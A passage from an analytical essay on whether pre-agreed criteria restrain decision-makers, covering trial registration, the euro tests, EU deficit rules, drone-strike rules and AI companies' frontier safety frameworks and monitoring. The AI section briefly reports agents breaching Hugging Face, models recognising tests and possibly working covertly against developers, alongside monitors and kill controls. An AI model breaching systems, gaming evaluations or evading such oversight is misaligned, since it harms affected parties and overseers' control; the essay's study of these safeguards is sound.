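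If the original manager's 80% rests on real knowledge, a replacement who starts from 50% will cancel some good products. A stop rule keeps the manager, but she has to use her knowledge when she sets the target, before the figures come in.

### Naming the result before the trial

When a medical trial measures twenty outcomes and the drug fails to reduce heart attacks, researchers face a related temptation to look for another outcome that improved and write about that instead. A public register is supposed to prevent this by requiring researchers to state the main outcome before the trial begins.

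Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, when researchers had to register their main outcome, only 2 (8%) did.

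The test here constrains what researchers may claim, and they have a reason to want a different result. The fall from 57% to 8% is much too large to be due to chance. But the study, like the one of the eight hospitals, compares one period with another and has no control group. Treatment for heart disease improved a great deal over those decades, so new drugs had less room to improve on it. Researchers may also have tested the most promising ideas first. Kaplan and Irvin found that changes in industry sponsorship or in the use of placebos didn't explain the drop, but they couldn't rule out everything else that had changed by 2000.

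The COMPare project, led by the British doctor Ben Goldacre, shows that a trial register does little if nobody reads it. In late 2015, his team checked every trial published over six weeks in five leading medical journals against the outcomes its researchers had specified in advance. Only nine of the 67 trials reported everything properly. In the others, researchers had left out outcomes they had specified, added new ones without saying so, or both. The average trial correctly reported about three-quarters of its main outcomes and just over half of its secondary ones.

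The team wrote to the journals about the other 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Two of the five journals published none, though all five had endorsed guidelines under which authors should declare such changes. The promise was public and written down, and anyone could detect a breach in an afternoon, but very little happened to those who broke it. Similarly little happened to the airline managers who had ignored their flight data.

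This conflicts with Kaplan and Irvin less than it might seem to. The heart trials were few, large and expensive, and their main outcomes were hard to change without anybody noticing. COMPare counted every outcome in every trial, including minor ones that hardly anyone would miss. Some changes may also have had honest reasons that the authors didn't mention.

Registered Reports, a format that some journals offer, go further. Researchers submit their question and method before they collect data, and the journal agrees to publish the paper whatever the result, if they follow the plan. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel and colleagues compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

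Some of the gap may reflect selection, because researchers chose which format to use. Someone with a long-shot hypothesis has good reason to pick the format that guarantees publication. More than half of the Registered Reports were also replications, which people often attempt because they doubt the original study. Among the rest, the success rate was still only about half. Selection would have to be very strong to explain the remaining gap, and it is hard to believe that psychologists guess right 96% of the time.

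### What separated the tests that held

| Test | Its job | Who judged the result, and what followed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical checklist in Copenhagen | Memory and communication | A nurse on the team ticked the boxes | Teams completed 47% of items and recorded 89% |
| Control check before take-off | Memory | The crew themselves | About 82% of business flights had a complete check |
| Abandoning an unstable approach | Restraint | The crew themselves, with little follow-up | Crews obeyed about 3% of the time |
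| Stop rule for a failing product | Restraint | The managers had committed to a rule beforehand | More managers stopped |
| Registering a trial's outcomes | Restraint | Editors, who often did not compare | 58 of 67 trials misreported outcomes |
| Registered Reports | Restraint | Journals accepted the paper before the results | 44% of first hypotheses succeeded, against 96% |

A clear, measurable trigger is not enough to make people stop. The rule on unstable approaches sets numerical limits for speed and descent, and a trial's register entry lists the outcomes to be measured. Both tests fail regularly because the people who want to continue also judge whether they may, and the people who could check that judgement do not check it.

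Severe punishment doesn't explain why people obey some tests and ignore others either. A psychologist who submits a Registered Report has little reason to hide a failed hypothesis, since the journal has already promised to publish the paper. The format removes most of the gain from cheating, so a small penalty is enough to keep people honest. Simonson and Staw's students were also easier to persuade to give up on a beer when failure had milder consequences for them. At most release gates, by contrast, the person who has to announce a "stop" bears all the bad consequences of it.

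How much of this carries over to real organisations is uncertain, because the stop rules for products worked in a laboratory and the psychologists volunteered for their constraint. More hopefully, a couple of airlines told Blajev and Curtis, off the record, that their crews went around on nearly 100% of unstable approaches. Nobody has published how these airlines do it, and they may count unstable approaches differently or be unusually strict about which pilots they hire. But if the figures are even roughly right, pilots with the same training and the same doubts about the rule can obey it almost every time, and the 3% rate at other airlines has a lot to do with what those airlines tolerate.

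## Do agreed criteria restrain governments that dispute who may decide?

Pilots who ignore a go-around rule still accept that their airline may write one, but governments often recognise no such authority. Ministers dispute which of them makes the final decision, states reject the judgement of international bodies, and a new president need not keep a predecessor's rules. Governments still write tests for themselves, but the result of a test can depend on who wins the dispute over applying it.

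### Five tests for the euro

Before the 1997 British election, the Labour leader Tony Blair wanted Gordon Brown, his finance spokesman, to say that there were "formidable obstacles" to joining the euro. Brown didn't want to go that far. He and his adviser Ed Balls came up with five economic tests instead, to keep the option open, according to *Ed Balls*, The Independent's report of a talk Balls later gave.

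HM Treasury (1997) published its first assessment that October, by which time Brown was chancellor (finance minister). One test was whether Britain's economy was similar enough to the euro area's to live permanently with the same interest rates (convergence), and another was whether it could adjust if problems arose (flexibility). The others were whether joining would help investment, the City of London's financial firms, and growth and jobs. Brown had set the tests, his own department assessed Britain against them, and he announced that Britain was not ready.

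In *The Euro*, a 2013 lecture, Dave Ramsden described the second assessment, which he had led. It took until June 2003 and drew on 18 supporting studies. Britain passed the City test but failed the convergence and flexibility tests, and it would pass the remaining two only after passing both of those.

The doubts had an economic basis. Brown asked Parliament to imagine inflation rising by one percentage point in Britain alone (Hansard, 2003). Outside the euro, British interest rates would tend to rise by about 1.5 points, so borrowing would cost half a point more after inflation and the economy would cool. Inside the euro, Britain would make up only a fifth of the economy that the European Central Bank had to consider, so rates would rise by only about a third of a point. Borrowing would become two-thirds of a point cheaper after inflation, and the boom would get worse.

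But nobody had said how much convergence was enough. The gap between British and euro-area short-term interest rates had fallen from 4 percentage points to 1.75 since 1997, but the Centre for European Reform (2003) pointed out that the Treasury gave no yardstick for judging such progress. The case for joining also had to be "clear and unambiguous", a phrase Balls recalled Blair insisting on. Balls thought this standard was impossible to satisfy. The Independent reported that Gus O'Donnell, a senior Treasury official, had told students that economics could never be clear and unambiguous and that the decision would ultimately be political. The Treasury denied that he had meant this.

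A test this loose leaves much to the judgment of whoever applies it. Ramsden called the Treasury "inherently cautious on currency choices" and acknowledged that this aligned the department's incentives with those of its political leaders. Balls, who oversaw the work for Brown, had opposed the single currency since the early 1990s, and the tests grew out of a pamphlet he wrote in 1992. A month before the result, the economist John Kay wrote in *Political decisions are not a matter of statistics* (2003) that any competent civil servant knows the job is to work out the answer the boss wants and adjust the assumptions to fit.

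Ramsden said that he never felt under pressure and formed his own view only in February 2003. The quality of the work is some evidence for his account. In *Assessing the Assessment*, written for the International Monetary Fund, Cottarelli and Escolano (2004) called its breadth and depth impressive and thought filling the gaps they found would not necessarily have changed the conclusion. Cautious examiners can still reach the right conclusion, but a "no" from people who already leaned towards "no" doesn't show that the tests restrained them.

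If the tests restrained anyone, it was Blair. *How the Blair government decided against adopting the euro* (Rentoul, 2016) describes the April 2003 meeting at which Ramsden gave Blair the verdict. Blair said that it was all very interesting but that he did not accept the conclusions. Over the following weeks, the two sides softened the wording but did not change the conclusion. Blair seems to have been held back by the tests, or at least by the chancellor who controlled them.

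Balls doubts even this. He came to think that Blair never really wanted to join, partly because Blair's own advisers had found that a referendum on the euro would be very difficult to win. Balls was on the winning side and has reason to play down the quarrel. But Michael Howard, speaking for the Conservative opposition, made a similar claim in Parliament on the day, saying that the government was avoiding a referendum because it knew it would lose.

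Howard's party had never agreed to the tests. Many opponents of the euro objected to handing control of monetary policy to a European body, and Brown had ruled that this constitutional issue should not stop Britain joining if the economic case was clear. Accepting the tests meant accepting that economists could settle the matter, which was a large part of the disagreement. Howard also asked whether the results were "allowed to change only in one direction". The results never changed, because the coalition government that took office in 2010 ruled out joining for that parliament and dropped the tests without applying them again.

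### Three per cent

Countries in the European Union have a test with a number in it. A government's deficit, the amount by which its spending exceeds its income in a year, should not be more than 3% of GDP, the value of everything the country produces. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004) sets out what should happen to a country that goes over. Simplified a little, the steps are:

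1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, reports the breach and recommends action.
2. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, decides whether the deficit is excessive.
3. If it is, the Council recommends measures and sets a deadline.
4. If the country has not taken adequate measures by then, the Council gives it formal notice to act.
5. A country that still does not comply may face sanctions, including fines.

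Germany and France both exceeded the deficit limit in 2002. *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact* dates the Commission's first report on Germany to November 2002 and on France to April 2003. The Council agreed that both had excessive deficits and set deadlines. After the deadlines passed, the Commission asked for formal notice, and on 25 November 2003 the Council voted on the request but did not reach the required majority. It then adopted its own conclusions, which suspended both procedures for as long as the two countries kept their promises.

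By then the ministers had already applied the numerical limit and accepted that the deficits were excessive. They still had to judge whether France and Germany had taken "adequate measures", and they knew they might one day have to explain their own deficits to the same meeting. They also had a decent economic argument for leniency. Tax receipts fall in a weak economy, so a fixed limit can force a government to cut spending at a bad time. In 2005 the EU changed its rules to take more account of the economic cycle.

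The Commission took the Council to court. In July 2004 the judges annulled the Council's conclusions because the Council had invented a kind of suspension the rules did not provide for and had rewritten its recommendations without a proposal from the Commission. But they also held that a failed vote was not a decision, so they could not annul the Council's refusal to act. Barthelemy (2004), in *Court Annuls EU Ministers’ Deficit Decision*, reported that the Commission, Germany and France each found something to like in the ruling. King (2004), in *Commission go-slow over budget deficits*, noted that the ruling seemed to leave the Council free to ignore the Commission's recommendations.

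The procedure therefore favoured the borrower by default, because every enforcement step needed a majority and a country could escape if ministers failed to agree. Making notice automatic unless a majority voted to block it would have prevented a country from escaping this way. It might not have changed the result in 2003, though, because the required majority of ministers backed their own, milder conclusions that day.

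Figures for later years come from the European Commission's *Compliance Tracker*, which compares budgets with the numerical limits and ignores the many legal exceptions. It covers the deficit rule and three others on debt, spending and the budget balance adjusted for the economic cycle. From 1998 to 2021, taking all countries and rules together, governments complied in just over half of cases. Sweden and Denmark managed two-thirds or more, and France and Italy a third or less. (The calculation applies some rules to years before they existed, so not every miss was a breach.)

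Compliance is poor evidence of restraint here, as it was with von Stein's treaties. In 2007, more than 80% of countries met the deficit and debt rules, largely because a boom had raised their revenues, and far fewer met the rules designed to adjust for the boom. The years from 2011 to 2013 are better evidence, because compliance with the deficit rule improved despite a bad economy, while most countries were under the deficit procedure or a rescue programme. But investors were also demanding cuts, and governments may have feared them more than the Commission.

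A smaller finding is more convincing. From 2011 the EU tolerated misses of up to 0.5% of GDP on two of the rules, and in the following years the average miss on both settled at around 0.5%. Governments apparently took the limit into account, but aimed for the largest miss it allowed.

The EU's 3% deficit limit is still in force, but eleven countries exceeded it in 2025, according to Statement's *Most EU Countries Breach Deficit and Debt Rules* (2026). Several were already under the excessive deficit procedure, and the Commission proposed opening a new one only for Bulgaria, according to its *Questions and answers on the 2026 European Semester Spring Package*. By then the EU had given 16 countries an escape clause for defence spending, which the Commission takes into account in its assessment, according to its *Questions and answers on the 2026 European Semester Autumn Package*. The European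 Fiscal Board, which advises the Commission, has drawn attention to how broadly the clause is being interpreted, though Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a serious reason for having one.

### Five criteria for going to war

After the United States led an invasion of Iraq in 2003 without UN Security Council authorisation, Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked a panel of senior figures how the UN should deal with threats to peace. Their report, the United Nations' *A more secure world* (2004), proposed five criteria for judging whether the use of force is legitimate. The Japan Times' *Intervention based on rules* (2005) lists them as seriousness of threat, proper purpose, last resort, proportional means and balance of consequences.

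Gareth Evans, a panel member and former foreign minister of Australia, worried in *When is it right to fight?* about states attacking over threats that were neither actual nor imminent while remaining "the sole judge" of whether the threat was real. Criteria might restrain them by breaking a general claim of danger into parts that other governments could check. A government with a hidden motive would have to explain why its stated purpose required this war at this time.

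The criteria are demanding if a government applies them honestly. Suppose it is 90% sure that a planned war meets each of the five criteria and treats them as independent. It should then be only about 59% sure that the war meets all five (0.9⁵). A government that is 70% sure of each should be about 17% sure of all five. Requiring all five therefore helps restrain governments, but it also makes agreement harder because moderate differences on each criterion become a large difference overall.

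Governments, however, usually form a view of a war first and then find that it meets all the criteria or fails them all. The Hoover Institution published a critique of the panel for treating disagreements of substance as problems of language, as if a new vocabulary would remove them. The international relations scholar Alex Bellamy has also argued that states which disagree about a war will disagree about whether it meets the criteria. In the case of Iraq, for example, Washington thought that Saddam Hussein had used up his last chance to disarm, while Paris thought that weapons inspectors needed more time. Both could have accepted "last resort" as a criterion without changing their minds about the invasion.

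The criterion of last resort comes closest to an actual checklist. At a meeting the Stanley Center held for the panel, a participant noted that the UN Charter already sets out a sequence of steps, from non-military pressure to force. One can verify whether a state has taken those steps, but people dispute whether it took them seriously or whether another month would have helped.

The panel wanted the Security Council to apply the criteria, but this shifted the dispute to the Council's decisions without settling it. Any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, so when the Council refuses to authorise a war, outsiders can't tell whether the case failed the criteria or a permanent member was protecting an ally. A government that considers the veto illegitimate then has an excuse to judge its own case. The United States also didn't get what it wanted in return for accepting the criteria.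 The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Addresses Global Security Issues* reported that the panel had declined to widen the right of self-defence in the way Washington had hoped. World leaders left the criteria out of the agreement they reached at a summit the following year.

### Near certainty

The United States has had more success in writing a test for itself, at least while one president is in office. In 2013, President Barack Obama issued guidance on killing suspected terrorists away from battlefields, mostly with drones. Its full title limits it to places outside "areas of active hostilities" (Siemion, 2017, *Presidential Policy Guidance*). Before a strike, officials needed "near certainty" that it would not injure or kill civilians, and the target had to pose a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans.

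President Donald Trump replaced the guidance in 2017. Just Security's *Assessing Biden's Counterterrorism Rules* reports that his version kept the near-certainty standard, although it dropped the requirement of an imminent threat. In practice, according to Middle East Eye, citing a New York Times report, his officials often made exceptions and could use a lower standard of "reasonable certainty" for adult men. The Stimson Center's *New US Drone Policy* describes how the administration also avoided the rules without needing an exception, by relabelling parts of Yemen and Somalia as areas of active hostilities, where looser battlefield rules applied.

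Joe Biden suspended Trump's rules when he became president and issued his own in October 2022. Under Biden's rules, strikes outside conventional war zones needed the president's permission and near certainty that no civilian would be harmed (Kokotakis, 2023). Trump returned to office and rescinded Biden's rules on 30 January 2025. The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026) confirms that Trump's first-term rules are back in force.

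It is hard to say how many lives any of these versions saved. Common Dreams (2021) cites Bureau of Investigative Journalism counts of 1,878 drone strikes in Obama's eight years and 2,243 in Trump's first two, or about 235 a year against 1,120. These counts don't measure deaths, and they cover countries from Afghanistan to Somalia. The near-certainty rule did not apply on the Afghan battlefield, so a rise in strikes there would not be evidence about the rule's effect.

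Casualty figures would help more, particularly the number of civilians killed per strike in the places the rule covered. But they would have to come from remote areas where investigators can rarely go and where the military and local people disagree about who was a civilian. Commanders may also have chosen different targets under different presidents. And a strict rule should mainly prevent strikes, which leaves no casualties to count.

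"Near certainty" also needs a number before anyone can check it. Just Security's *Assessing Biden's New Policy Framework for Counterterrorism Direct Action* mentions a strike in Somalia that reportedly caused an unexpected casualty despite the standard. If near certainty means a 95% chance that no civilian is harmed, there is still a 64% chance that at least one of 20 strikes meeting the standard will harm a civilian. At 99%, the chance is 18%. Neither one harmful strike nor a short run of harmless ones therefore proves whether the standard was followed.

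### The next government

The drone rules constrained commanders more than presidents. Under Biden, commanders needed approval for strikes and could be refused. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reported that the 2025 change let them authorise strikes themselves and widened the range of people they could target. A president's test constrains subordinates, who accept the president's right to command them, but the president can waive it. Just Security noted that Biden could have done so without the public knowing.

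The next president can abolish the rule. Biden's rules lasted a little over two years, until someone who disagreed with them had the power to end them. This is a weakness in a test meant to restrain people with different beliefs. A successor never promised to follow the rule and may not lose any reputation by scrapping it. If voters chose the new president partly to undo the old one's work, scrapping it may even be popular. Tyler's finding that people obey authorities they consider legitimate doesn't help here, because the successor is now the legitimate authority.

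It is also not obvious that a new government should be bound by its predecessor's criteria. Elster observed that people who write constitutions often mean to bind others, and a government that lost an election has a weak claim to keep deciding how its rivals use force. The same applies to the coalition that dropped Brown's tests. It had its own view of the euro, and voters had not asked the Treasury to keep checking whether the tests were met.

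Writing a test into a treaty solves part of this problem. No single government could repeal the 3% limit, and it has outlasted every finance minister who voted in November 2003. But those ministers suspended its enforcement, and later ones added exceptions. When opponents can't easily abolish a rule, they have more reason to weaken its enforcement, so the EU has kept the limit and compromised on what happens when a country exceeds it.

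### Having to explain

Defenders of such criteria can accept all this and still argue that a government that breaks a public test has to explain itself, which makes acting harder. The euro tests are probably their best example. By April 2003 the Treasury had 2,000 sets of its studies waiting at the printers. Blair could have dismissed Brown and ordered a "yes", but the new chancellor would have had to publish it alongside 18 volumes of evidence that pointed the other way, and then win a referendum. The ministers who suspended the deficit procedure also had to defend themselves in court, where they partly lost.

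There is some sign of this with drones too. Trump could have deleted "near certainty" from the rules in 2017 but didn't, perhaps because doing so had become awkward. But because the rules were secret, his officials could keep the words and make exceptions without having to justify them publicly. According to the ACLU's *Statement on President Biden's New Rules on Drone Strikes and Lethal Force* (2022), Obama's and Trump's rules came out only in 2016 and 2021, after the ACLU (a civil liberties group) and the New York Times had sued.

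Justifications can also become routine. The White House's 2026 account describes American strikes in 2025 on both Yemen and Iran's nuclear sites as "necessary and proportionate" acts of self-defence. Those terms are close to the UN panel's criteria and may be accurate, but an official can write them about nearly any operation. Disclosure can also come late. At the end of February 2025, Air & Space Forces Magazine could not establish when Trump's looser rules had taken effect, and the White House did not respond to its questions. The date appeared a year later in a legally required report. By then, the United States had used force in Somalia, Yemen, Syria, Iraq, Iran, Nigeria and two stretches of ocean.

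## How do AI companies' release gates work?

AI companies can waive their own release gates, much as an American president can waive the rules he sets for his commanders. A company publishes its gates in a frontier safety framework, a policy on which safeguards a model needs if it has certain abilities. ("Frontier" models are among the most capable that exist when a company builds them.) The company writes the framework, tests its own models, judges the results and can amend the framework.

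### From test to release

Suppose OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has trained a model that is unusually good at breaking into computer systems. The route to release comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, and OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the post that announced that version. It runs roughly like this:

1. OpenAI tests what the model can do and writes a Capabilities Report.
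2. It compares the results with two thresholds, High and Critical. An internal group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the report.
3. The threshold determines what OpenAI has to do. At High, it must "sufficiently" minimise the risks before release. At Critical, it must also do so during development, even if it never plans to release the model.
4. OpenAI describes its safeguards, and the evidence that they work, in a Safeguards Report.
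5. The Safety Advisory Group reads both reports, assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether to release.
6. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation.
7. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

Everyone who makes a decision before the last step works for OpenAI. Directors may come from outside, but they sit on the company's own board, and the process gives outsiders with concerns no way to appeal. The framework also allows leadership to reject the group's advice. If leadership released a model that the group had advised holding back, it would be overriding the group, but the release would formally count as an ordinary decision, rather like Mulloy's waivers for the Shuttle.

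Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's experts assess the dangers and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. The officer is Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The chief executive and the officer then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. The board and the trust must also approve the decision only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger that other companies' models pose anyway.

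The officer also proposes changes to the policy and interprets it. Mulloy had a similar combination of powers over the launch constraint, but more people can see what Anthropic's officer is doing. At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report, and staff can report breaches anonymously. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

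Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months rather than with each release, so they work more like regular inspections than gates. But a significantly more capable public model needs its own risk analysis when it is released. For a model used only inside the company, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also covers a review process before internal deployment and a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the company's risk assessment.

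### Three frameworks side by side

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the third of the best-known texts. The company published version 3.1 on 17 April, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July. In early November Anthropic was considering another update to preserve human control over the development of its models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. OpenAI published a separate document on its legal duties in May 2026 and said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

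| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon; help with novel ones; possible sabotage by a model; automated research | High and Critical, within each category of danger that OpenAI tracks | Critical Capability Levels, and a further set of levels new in version 3.1 |
| What a crossing triggers | The safeguards that Anthropic has planned for that threshold, and an account in the next Risk Report | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too | Plans to reduce the risk |
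| Training as well as release? | Reports cover some models in internal use; the policy requires a delay to development only in certain situations involving rivals | Yes, at Critical | Google DeepMind looks for the levels throughout a model's life |
| Assessor | Company experts, then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The Safety Advisory Group, then company leadership | Mainly the company itself |
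| Outside review | Compulsory if a model crosses the automated-research threshold and the public report leaves out important information; the trust can also ask for one | Four outside groups, under separate agreements from November 2026 | Outside parties, where the company finds this "required or appropriate" |
| Who may amend | The chief executive and the officer propose; the board approves after consulting the trust | OpenAI | Google DeepMind, which Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* shows had issued four versions by April 2026 |

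The companies' gates don't all cover the same risks. The model that was good at breaking into computers would meet a threshold at OpenAI, but none of Anthropic's four thresholds is about hacking. Anthropic may still hold such a model back for other reasons, since its safety work isn't limited to this policy.

Google DeepMind's framework gives outsiders the least information about who decides. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new levels and a higher security standard, but called the new governance section thin and objected that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

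### "Sufficient", "strong" and "adequate"

It is much harder to establish whether OpenAI has "sufficiently" minimised a risk than whether a hydrogen reading is above 16%. The optimist and the pessimist in the launch example could both use the word sincerely and reach opposite conclusions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly criticises the framework's sections on safeguards for mostly giving no level of assurance, so that the text wasn't much of a commitment.

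In its policy, Anthropic recommends that all AI developers make a "strong argument" that their models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. The company concedes that developers may differ greatly in what they consider good risk assessment. It would prefer that third parties decide whether each leading developer's arguments are adequate. Without that review, each developer decides whether its own argument is strong.

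There are reasonable arguments for the loose wording. Anthropic once listed specific controls for future levels of AI ability and found the lists too rigid. It also gave up on naming its tests in advance, because the most accurate ones changed often and fixed tests might miss new dangers or raise false alarms. Kaplow made a similar argument for legal standards, but the judge who applies them isn't a party to the case, whereas Anthropic interprets its own wording.

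*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored what 12 companies' frameworks commit them to, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

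All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for big decisions such as pausing development, and it often wasn't clear who had the final say or a veto. Seven scored zero on internal audit.

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written down, and a company may do more or less than that. Scoring also took judgement, and the standard came from a framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, was on the team. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since published new versions of their documents. The vague wording matters more here than the exact percentages, because nobody can show that a company has broken a promise that it "may consider" something.

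### Gates before release

A company that gates only its releases can keep training a dangerous model and using it in-house, and that model can do damage before any customer has it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) breached the AI company Hugging Face, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. During research, staff keep the model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment. During internal deployment, employees use it while OpenAI tests its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) and monitors it closely. During external deployment, customers use it, and OpenAI must guard against misuse and misalignment on a large scale. A model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next.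 The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the move, so someone must decide when it should.

Internal deployment needs its own gate because employees can connect the model to the wider internet, Slack, and the company's code and internal systems. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the post, OpenAI relies more at this stage on alignment, system-level safeguards and live monitoring. It has also built a "Control Room" that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of someone giving the order. This control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so projects don't have to build their own.

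OpenAI wants another gate during training, before large runs of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier RL run continues. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

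Stelling and colleagues describe the usual arguments in a safety case: the model lacks the ability to do serious harm, safeguards would prevent the harm, or the model is unlikely to attempt it. As models improve, developers can no longer argue that the model lacks the ability, and they have to rely on the other two arguments, which are harder to test. Requiring a safety case would also put the burden of proof on the developer. That fits Boisjoly's approach to the Shuttle, because a training run that produces a more capable model than any before it is almost by definition outside the tested range.

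The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported that OpenAI's September guidelines applied only to RL training. The guidelines recommended tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, with specific thresholds that would block progress. They also recommended an alert system that could pause a run automatically. That month, OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and was still writing a framework for them. By November, according to IT之家, it was introducing a safety-case process that requires stronger evidence of alignment throughout training.

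OpenAI uses software to inspect a model's activity as it works and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which raise an alert if a serious breach looks likely. Staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. The Deepwater Horizon crew carried on after an unexplained reading, whereas OpenAI's staff should stop if they can't show that an alert is false. The rule is weaker because OpenAI's own staff decide what counts as a false alarm, and half an hour may be too short for a difficult case.

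Anthropic also sets conditions for starting pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had tightened these conditions and delayed its next model by at least six weeks.

### A threshold with a number in it

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is more measurable than most. It is crossed if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically, which Anthropic defines as double the usual rate.

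Progress has doubled, in this sense, when one year brings the gain of two normal years. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and get three times as much out of each unit, for a ninefold gain. Two normal years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so doubled progress would bring that gain in one year. Anthropic compares the rate with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and also with the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. It must be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

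The threshold compares the rate of progress with both what it would have been without AI and what it was before. If progress without AI would have slowed to a threefold gain a year, and AI keeps it at ninefold, AI has doubled the rate, because a ninefold gain is two threefold gains in a row. But ninefold is no faster than before, so the threshold isn't met. Anthropic clarified this in July 2026, because it said the threshold should capture the start of a runaway process. The reasoning is fair, but nobody can observe how fast the company would have progressed without AI, so any figure for the speedup still depends on a judgement.

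METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, shows how much readers of the same evidence can differ. METR, the nonprofit that first proposed such policies, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. NDTV reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, though METR's team had some disagreements.

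Five days later, Anthropic told the American financial regulator that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. This is possible only because the threshold covers expected as well as observed acceleration.

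METR's outside review at least recorded a disagreement before Anthropic changed its position. METR had access to internal data for about 11 weeks, but Anthropic could redact non-public information, and its redactions limited the detail METR could publish about the acceleration.

OpenAI's four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, work under similar limits. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest RL run. Apollo will look for signs that models could work covertly against their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger Zvi, describes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose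 that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Zvi thought the assessors were well chosen but had less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

### When nobody can rule it out

A company can wait to apply safeguards until it has shown that a model is over a threshold, or it can apply them by default until it has shown that the model isn't. OpenAI took the second, more cautious approach in August 2026, when it put its strictest controls on a model called Astra because the model "may" have critical hacking abilities. Anthropic adopted a similar principle in 2024, requiring a positive case that its models were far enough from its thresholds.

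The choice affects whether people with different beliefs will agree. Suppose an optimist thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is over the threshold, and a pessimist thinks 60%. A test then gives a reassuring result, as it would for 90% of models under the threshold and, mistakenly, for 10% of those over it.

| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crossing before the test | 10% | 60% |
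| Safeguards if a crossing is more likely than not? | No | Yes |
| Safeguards unless the chance is below 5%? | Yes | Yes |
| Chance of a crossing after the test | 1.2% | 14% |
| Safeguards if a crossing is more likely than not? | No | No |
| Safeguards unless the chance is below 5%? | No | Yes |

Before the test, both accept safeguards under the cautious rule, because even the optimist isn't confident enough to rule out a crossing. After the test, only the optimist is confident enough to drop them. If a better test wrongly reassured people about only 1% of the models over the threshold, the pessimist's estimate of the chance of a crossing would fall to 1.6%, and both would agree to drop the safeguards. The cautious rule therefore gives a developer who wants to release a good reason to pay for accurate tests.

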